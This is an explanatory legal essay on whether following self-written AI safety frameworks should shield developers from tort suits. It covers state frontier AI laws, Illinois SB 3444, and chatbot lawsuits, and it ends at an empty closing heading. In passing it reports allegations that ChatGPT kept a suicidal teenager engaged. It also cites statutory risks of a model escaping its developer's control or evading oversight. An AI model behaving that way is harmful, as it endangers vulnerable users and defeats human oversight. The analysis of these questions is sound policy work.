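# Should following self-written safety frameworks shield AI developers from tort claims?

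## The question, and the legal terms it needs

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The major ones publish safety frameworks, documents in which they set out how they will assess and reduce severe risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Each developer writes its own framework and can amend it, and no outside body approves the content. Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to have a framework and follow it. Some legislators have proposed that following the framework should also protect a developer when injured people sue it for damages.

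Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test every new model for the ability to help with cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold the developer chose. The developer runs the tests, the model scores just below the threshold, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. A few months later, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that disables a hospital's systems, and patients come to harm. Should the patients be able to sue the developer, even though it did everything it had promised to do?

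By default, such patients can sue the developer, though it is much less certain that they would win. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the general duty to take reasonable care already covers AI developers. One of its examples is a worm that a criminal could not have built without a carelessly released model.

### What a tort claim is

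A tort claim is a civil suit for damages by someone who says that another's wrongful conduct or defective product injured them. It doesn't require a contract, so it doesn't matter that the patients never signed anything with the developer. The duty of care extends to everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. American tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so there are about fifty versions, and a legislature can change its state's version by statute.

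In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not". A design-defect claim focuses more on the product than on the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff argues that the design was unreasonably dangerous, and in many states must show that a safer one was feasible. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's warnings or instructions were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the injury.

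Design-defect and failure-to-warn claims usually come under products liability. Lawyers often call it strict, meaning that a maker can owe damages however careful it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues think "a mix" is more accurate, since some of its tests closely resemble negligence. They also observed in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was built into a physical one. If that holds for AI models, plaintiffs will have to rely mostly on negligence.

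The hospital's patients would have trouble proving more than one element. They would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as setting a lower threshold or perhaps testing more thoroughly. They would also have to trace the worm to this model and show that the missing safeguards would have stopped it. The criminal's role could also be an obstacle, because courts tend to find that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies acknowledge that people may misuse their models, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect this to help plaintiffs. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse because they thought such suits would be bad policy, and courts in some states could do the same for AI companies.

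If the law barred such claims, the most obvious loss would be compensation, since the patients, the hospital and their insurers would have to bear the harm themselves. Tort law also deters, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, including by taking precautions that no regulator has thought to require. Van der Merwe and colleagues rest much of their case on deterrence. They add that courts spread over many states are harder to lobby than a single agency, and that a court assesses a developer's care after the event, on the facts of one case, while a regulator has to write its rules in advance for a technology that may change faster than the rules do.

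Lawsuits also uncover information. If a claim survives the first motions to dismiss it, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, a stage called discovery. In the hospital case, discovery might turn up an engineer's warning that the threshold was too high.

Tort law does all of this imperfectly. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts develop the law slowly. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it no extra reason to guard against harm beyond that amount. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. For reasons like these, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, though they want both. They accept that a legislature may decide to shield developers from liability if they comply with regulatory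 requirements, but advise caution before it does. That concession concerns requirements set by public authorities and does not obviously extend to requirements the defendant wrote.

### How following a rule can defeat a claim

A compliance defense is a rule under which following a stated standard defeats or weakens a tort claim. Its strength varies a great deal.

Compliance has its weakest legal effect when it counts only as evidence of care. The developer tells the jury that it followed the standard, the patients reply that the standard was too low, and the jury decides. This is the ordinary American position even for standards that a government wrote. Courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary for avoiding liability but not sufficient, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

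A rebuttable presumption is stronger. The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the patients prove otherwise. In a negligence claim they already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption's effect depends largely on what the legislature requires to rebut it. If ordinary evidence is enough, the presumption may change little. If the patients need "clear and convincing" evidence, or proof of a particular kind of misconduct, it can come close to ending the case.

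A liability shield (also called immunity or a safe harbor) ends the case once the developer shows that it complied. The jury never considers whether the threshold was sensible. If the judge can decide compliance from the written filings, the suit may end before discovery begins, so the engineer's warning stays in the company's files. Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that tied immunity to a developer's own protocol, is an example.

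Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort law, can produce the same result. It is express when Congress bars states by statute from imposing certain requirements. It is implied when Congress included no such bar but state and federal law conflict, for instance because a company cannot obey both at once, or because the state duty would obstruct what Congress set out to do. The judge in a preemption dispute decides which government gets to set the rule, not whether the company was careful, so a company can win even where a jury would have found its product unreasonably dangerous. Unlike preemption, a compliance defense needs no federal law, because a state can write the defense into its own tort law.

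A safety framework is a private document, so it cannot preempt state law unless Congress gives it that effect. Congress has been considering a different kind of preemption for AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft would spare laws of general applicability, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Negligence law applies generally, so the patients' claim would probably survive. State laws that require safety frameworks would be the most likely to be blocked.

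Legislators who want a statute to leave tort law alone can include a savings clause, a provision that keeps the statute from displacing other law. All three state laws have one.

### What a safety framework contains

The major developers wrote frameworks before any law made them, and the California legislature acknowledged as much in its findings. The state laws then fixed a list of ten topics, which is nearly the same in each. A developer must describe:

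- how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
- the mitigations it applies in the light of those assessments;
- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
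- when and how it updates the framework;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that is meant to make all this happen;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

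These are topics to cover, and each developer decides what to put under them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis says explicitly that the bill set no particular standards and that developers had only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. As far as the text goes, a lax threshold would satisfy the California law just as a strict one would. New York requires the description "in detail", which may rule out the vaguest frameworks but does not require a stricter threshold.

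The developer can also change the document easily, since nobody else has to agree. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

These laws also cover a narrower set of harms than people sue over. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The hospital worm could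 easily fall outside this definition, for example if it injured 40 patients or if the criminal directed the model at every step. A framework that covered only what the statute requires might then not address the risk that came true, and following it would be poor evidence that the developer had taken care against that risk.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California was first, with SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported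 the Illinois bill (Daily Herald, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*).

The framework duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
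| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
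| Private suits under the law | None created, except for employees over retaliation | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Existing tort duties | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

In all three states, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that promises more therefore risks more penalties, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A liability shield that also depended on compliance with the framework would give them a second reason to write frameworks that are easy to follow.

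None of the three laws contains such a shield. Under the savings clause in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted bill, the new duties add to duties under other law without relieving anyone of them, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have clauses in almost the same words. So although the hospital's patients could not sue for breach of the AI statute itself, they could still sue for negligence, and following the framework would give the developer no new defense to that claim.

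New York's legislators added a sentence to the RAISE Act providing that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. The sentence remains in the codified text, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). It preserves an ordinary causation argument but does not make compliance a defense.

These laws contain one real compliance defense, and it is limited. State officials may designate a federal standard, and a developer that declares it will follow that standard then counts as complying with state law to the extent that it follows the standard. In California and New York the defense covers only the reporting of safety incidents, while in Illinois it can cover the whole Act. In either case, it protects the developer from the state's penalties but does not affect tort suits.

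The three laws differ most on outside checking. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Before passing their law, California legislators dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois kept an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the Act, on any material deviations, and on the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that ignored its own threshold, but would not assess whether the threshold was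 adequate. Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act would add a further outside check on developers.

### Why medical products are the comparison

Makers of medical products, like AI developers, draft most of the documents that matter when they are sued. They design the drug or device, run or pay for the studies, and usually write the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, examines some products more closely than others. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, a full review before sale, and the maker then needs permission for any design or label change that affects safety. Many more devices get 510(k) clearance, a lighter review in which the FDA checks whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The FDA also approves the labels of brand-name drugs, but the maker can strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, while a generic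 maker must use the brand's label. Courts have treated injured patients very differently depending on the product's route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims over a device with premarket approval. An AI safety framework gets less outside review than any of these products, because no agency has to examine its content before the developer releases a model.

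## What a company's own safety policy counts for in court now

California, New York and Illinois did not change tort law, so a developer sued over an injury today has to defend itself under the ordinary rules of negligence and products liability. Judges made most of those rules in cases about much simpler technology.

### Industry custom and government standards

The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, and the owner argued that it could not have been careless to do what nearly everyone did. Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument in 1932. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable,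 but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care is required. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to the low cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, if every major AI developer tested its models for a single day before release, a jury could still find that a day was too short.

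Courts take a similar view of standards that a government wrote. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which do not bind judges but often persuade them. Under § 288C of the Second Restatement of Torts, a defendant that complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. The Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm keeps this rule in § 16 and adds that compliance is evidence of care. Under the same section, a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that would have required breaking the law. For defective products, § 4(b) of the products liability volume allows a jury to consider compliance with a safety regulation and still find the product defective. Legislatures can give compliance more weight for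 particular products, as Michigan did for approved drugs.

Under the commentary to § 4, compliance may occasionally be conclusive. The standard should be recent and address the specific design or warning in dispute, and the court should be confident that a full, fair and expert process produced it. A self-written safety framework would do well on recency, since the state laws require a yearly review. It might also do well on addressing the issue in dispute, because the patients in the hospital case object specifically to the cyberattack threshold. It would struggle to meet the process requirement, because the company relying on the framework was the only party that decided its contents.

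Breaking a government rule usually has a much larger effect than following one. Under § 4(a), a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation targets. In negligence cases, many states treat an unexcused violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute aimed to prevent that kind of accident. Failing to meet an industry standard has a similar but milder effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat it as strong evidence of negligence.

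### A company's internal rules

A company's internal rules have less authority than statutes or industry customs, since no legislature enacted them and no industry adopted them. The Indiana Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* shows how courts tend to treat such rules. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the garden section of a Wal-Mart and sued. Wal-Mart's store manual was in evidence, and the trial judge told the jurors that violations of it tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. The jury found for Wright.

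The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The legal standard is what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the company thinks that is. A store may have a strict rule about spills to look tidy, protect its merchandise, or do better than the law requires. The court also wanted companies to be able to adopt best practices without turning them into legal duties. Jurors could still consider a violation of the manual along with the other evidence.

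The reasoning in *Wright* protected Wal-Mart from having its own manual raise the legal standard it had to meet, but it would also prevent a defendant from lowering that standard by writing a lax manual.

States differ on how much of this evidence a jury may hear. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a police department's own safety rules were admissible on the question of due care, although they did not set the standard of care. New York's highest court took a stricter view in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence when the rule requires more than reasonable care. An AI developer could use that argument in New York if its framework required more than reasonable care.

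| Standard | If the defendant followed it | If the defendant broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or safety regulation | Evidence of care, rarely conclusive | Often negligence or a defect in itself |
| Industry custom or standard | Evidence of care, not conclusive | Evidence of negligence, often strong |
| The company's own policy | Weak evidence of care | Usually admissible as evidence of negligence, but not the legal standard |

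The bottom row is lopsided because a written policy that the company ignored can make the plaintiff's case easier to prove. A plaintiff normally has to show, often with paid experts, that the defendant could have foreseen the danger and that a workable precaution existed. The ignored policy can be strong evidence of both. It may also support punitive damages, which typically require something like conscious disregard of a known risk.

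A company that followed its own safety policy proves only that it met a standard it set for itself. This still helps against an accusation of recklessness, because it shows that the company thought about the risk and had a process for dealing with it. If the policy is at least as strict as those of competitors, it is also evidence of industry custom.

In the hospital case, the developer can show that it followed its own safety framework. If the model had instead scored above the threshold and the developer had released it without the safeguards the framework required, the patients could read the framework to the jury as evidence against the developer.

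### What this means for frontier AI

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. No law requires developers to follow it, but a court could consult it when deciding what counts as reasonable practice. They seem right that such standards can serve as evidence, but this gives little support to a liability shield, because a judge who can find an industry's custom too weak can also find a voluntary standard too weak. Their argument is also stronger for a federal agency's standard than for a document the defendant wrote.

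In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind frontier AI systems. Many earlier scholars preferred other doctrines, such as strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence fits better because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the developer. If courts agree, safety policies will matter a good deal in litigation, and much more than they would under strict liability, because negligence depends on how carefully the developer behaved.

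Ramakrishnan also wants courts to add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The plaintiff would then have much less need to find a broken promise in the developer's documents. But the doctrine might not help the hospital's patients. The model that wrote the worm did what its user asked, so the patients would probably still have to show that releasing the model without safeguards was careless.

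Ramakrishnan's main worry about tort law is that it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, when society relies heavily on them to do both. The lopsided treatment of internal policies could make this worse, since precise written commitments are the easiest for a plaintiff to prove the developer broke. One argument for a shield is that this exposure leads firms to write vague frameworks.

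Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They think thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, and they cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that good governance records can help an operator. That is, the records help a company whose practice matches them. This evidence may not apply to AI, because the nuclear industry has a federal regulator and a statutory cap on liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body, so that courts would not have to rely on the company's word alone.

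### How plaintiffs are using AI companies' policies

Current lawsuits mostly concern chatbots rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on familiar doctrines such as strict products liability and negligence. The plaintiffs have also drawn heavily on the companies' own documents.

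Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* draws on the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

The Raines use the Preparedness Framework to argue that OpenAI broke its own rules. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before a Google event, although the framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. The link to Adam's death is fairly weak, because the framework deals with catastrophic risks. The Raines try to strengthen it by alleging that the rush also left contradictions in the Model Spec.

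The Raines use the Model Spec very differently. According to them, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI instructed it in the new Model Spec to give users space to feel heard, point them to crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care, though the Spec still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Raines argue that ChatGPT kept Adam talking because OpenAI had instructed it to, which means that much of their complaint is about a policy the product followed. The 2022 rule helps them show that a safer design was feasible.

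If a statute had made following the Model Spec a defense, the same history would have favored OpenAI, because the revised rules would have become the standard and the 2022 rule would have been irrelevant. Future plaintiffs will have a similar record for safety frameworks, because the state AI laws make developers publish material changes.

The Raines also attack OpenAI's tests. They infer from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model, that the company had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, on which the model scored 100% in a category covering self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. A safety framework can have the same weakness if the tests a developer passes under it do not resemble real use.

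OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his misuse of the platform, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). These are mainly arguments about causation, and they could succeed even if a jury had a low opinion of OpenAI's policies.

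The rulings so far are about procedure or the pleadings. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine* (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026), and stayed them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April, a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI proceed alongside a related state case, deciding only that the two cases did not overlap enough to justify a pause (Daily Journal, 2026). Neither ruling addressed how much a safety policy should count in court.

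In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida in 2025 allowed a mother to pursue products liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but the judge, quoted in Futurism, replied that they had not explained why. If other courts also treat chatbots as products, plaintiffs will depend less on negligence claims.

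The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 most resemble the hospital case, because they depend on a threshold that OpenAI chose. The company's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, it said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

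The plaintiffs dispute this. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

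Under ordinary negligence law, the plaintiffs can argue both that OpenAI misapplied its threshold and that a reasonable company would have had a lower one. If following its own policy shielded OpenAI from liability, they could make only the first argument, and they would need discovery of the investigators' internal messages to make it.

All of this assumes the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a judge accepts that argument, the jury never hears about the company's policies. Courts are generally reluctant to find that an internal policy creates a duty the law does not otherwise impose.

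Published safety promises can also expose a company to lawsuits outside tort law. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as one example. In such a case, the state argues that the public was misled, so it can rely on the difference between what the company promised and what it did, without proving that this difference injured a particular person.

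### How SB 1047 would have weighed a protocol

California nearly put the ordinary approach into an AI statute in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety and security protocol, and also to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use.

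In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

The bill made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". In the hospital case, following its protocol would have counted in the developer's favor, but the court could still have asked whether the threshold was adequate. The comparison with other developers resembles the evidence of custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. Because that comparison was not conclusive, a developer could not have escaped liability by showing that all its competitors were equally lax.

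The list applied to enforcement suits by the Attorney General, so it would not have governed the patients' own claim, though judges might have borrowed from it. SB 53, which California passed a year later, kept the requirement for a written document but left out the duty of reasonable care.

### The European Union's defense for obeying the law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes a company's diligence less important because an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims based on fault, since the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability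 Directive in 2025.

The Directive does contain a compliance defense, in Article 11, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Following a safety framework does not qualify on its face, because the framework is a company document. A developer could answer that it wrote its framework to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that makers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks.

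This defense probably fails, because it applies only if obeying the law caused the defect. The AI Act requires a developer to reduce the risk of serious cyberattacks, but not to set a high threshold for adding safeguards. If the developer could have chosen a lower threshold and still obeyed the Act, the defect came from its own choice. The defense would work if the law required a particular feature and that feature turned out to be dangerous.

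A framework could become evidence in a European case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and internal assessments. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

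## The Illinois bill that tied immunity to a developer's own protocol

Under California's SB 1047, a court would have weighed a developer's protocol along with other evidence of care. Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham of Chicago filed on February 4, 2026, went much further. A developer that followed its own protocol would have been immune from liability for certain catastrophes unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill stalled in committee that May. The details of its six pages still matter because they determine how much a developer would have to do to qualify for immunity.

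### What the bill offered

The shield in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applied only to "critical harm". The bill defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a human did it.

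The hospital worm would probably not have qualified. It hurt the patients of a single hospital, and a criminal used the model to write it, which looks like meaningful human intervention. Those patients could have sued as before. But if the model had spread the worm on its own and seriously injured hundreds of patients across the state, the shield could have blocked all their claims.

The developer's liability would therefore have grown with the number of victims and then dropped to nothing. If each serious injury were worth $5 million in damages, a careless developer would owe $495 million for 99 of them and nothing for 100. The bill left most litigation alone, including suits like the Raines', but it removed liability for very large harms, which are the ones developers mainly write safety frameworks to prevent.

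To get the shield, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety and security protocol on seven listed topics, and had adhered to it "prior to the release" of the model;
- it published a transparency report at release, summarizing the results of its assessments and the steps it had taken to address the risks.

Press accounts often left out the developer's duty to follow its own protocol. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, mentioned only the publication of reports and the absence of intent or recklessness. The bill's official synopsis also omits the duty, which may be why reporters did. If publication were enough, a developer could post a protocol, ignore it and keep its immunity. With the duty included, victims could try to defeat immunity by showing that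 the developer had skipped a promised test.

The recklessness exception would have helped them less, because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that fault typically does not matter in claims over highly dangerous activities, and that the bill set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

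### How easily a developer could have met the conditions

No agency, auditor or other outside body would have reviewed the protocol. A court could have checked that it covered the seven topics, but the bill required only a "high-level summary" of each. For the risk thresholds, the developer had to give an illustrative summary of actions it "may take" if a model reached them. A protocol could thus satisfy the bill without committing the developer to any particular action when a model turned out to be dangerous, and a developer that took no action could still have adhered to its protocol.

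The bill also had no rule about changing the protocol. If a model scored above the developer's threshold for cyberattacks a week before launch, the developer could raise the threshold, publish the revised protocol and release the model without the extra safeguards. It could then fairly argue that it had adhered to its published protocol. Victims would have to argue that the change itself was reckless.

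Another problem is that the adherence condition covered only what happened "prior to the release," even though a protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm after deployment. A developer that promised round-the-clock monitoring and then canceled it after launch would apparently have kept its immunity, again unless a court found it reckless. Decisions about dangerous users generally come long after a model's release, as did OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

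The bill would have required no protocol or report for a new model if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between it and a model the developer had already evaluated. This makes some sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would waste time, and a court could have asked whether the developer's judgment was reasonable. But the developer would have made that judgment before running the tests that might have proved it wrong, and detecting unexpected jumps in capability is one of the main purposes of such tests.

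Developers could also have qualified through other regimes. If a developer had produced a protocol in a broadly similar way, Illinois would have treated it as compliant once it did one of two things:

- agreed to follow the EU's safety and security rules under Article 56 of its AI Act, which provides for codes of practice;
- made an agreement with a federal agency that let the agency study its models, supported evaluations of them, and allowed the agency to release information about the public ones.

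The European route would at least have brought in requirements that the developer had not written alone. But the developer only had to agree to them, and the shield did not depend on whether it then followed them. Under the federal route, a model did not have to pass the agency's evaluation. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the two routes as requirements, which made the bill sound stricter than it was.

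Another clause covered developers that complied with a "substantially similar" framework law in another state. California's SB 53 might have counted, in which case a developer could have claimed immunity in Illinois by obeying a law that expressly preserves tort claims.

The bill also let developers redact the protocol and the report to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help a criminal. But the bill gave nobody the right to see the full documents before an accident, so outsiders could not have judged whether a redacted threshold was strict or lax. After an accident, victims might have obtained the documents in discovery if their suit reached that stage.

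### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Cunningham described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. He chaired the subcommittee that heard it on April 9. Tolomia reported that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying in support of the bill, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the most serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses.

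The patchwork argument supports having one set of safety rules, but it is a weak reason for one state to grant immunity. A catastrophe on this scale would probably injure people in several states, and many of them could sue under their own state's law. Illinois's immunity would have added another difference between state laws.

Anthropic came out against the bill in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an overstatement, since the bill still allowed claims over reckless conduct and smaller harms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil has a side in this debate, since he has worked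 with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. But his objection holds even though the bill required a developer to follow its protocol to get immunity, because the developer decided what the protocol said. Experts who spoke to Munis thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

In May, Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," the bill's central provision. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she wrote, and some people had taken this as an endorsement.

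This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The protocol, adherence to it and the transparency report were all conditions of immunity, so a developer that didn't want immunity could have ignored them. Without the immunity provision, the bill would have required almost nothing. A company could sincerely have liked the protocol requirements and disliked the immunity, but it would have needed a different bill to get one without the other.

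OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed SB 315, the framework law with outside audits that Illinois enacted in July. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill, and suggested that the company might simply have been responding to the political mood.

Cunningham also moved on from SB 3444. On May 13, he presented a package of eight AI bills that drew partly on nearly 11 hours of hearings, according to Schweikert's *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The package included SB 315 but not SB 3444. The Senate had repeatedly extended the committee deadline for SB 3444, and on May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, according to the action history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). Bills that miss a deadline often go no further than that committee.

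### What a self-written shield does to incentives

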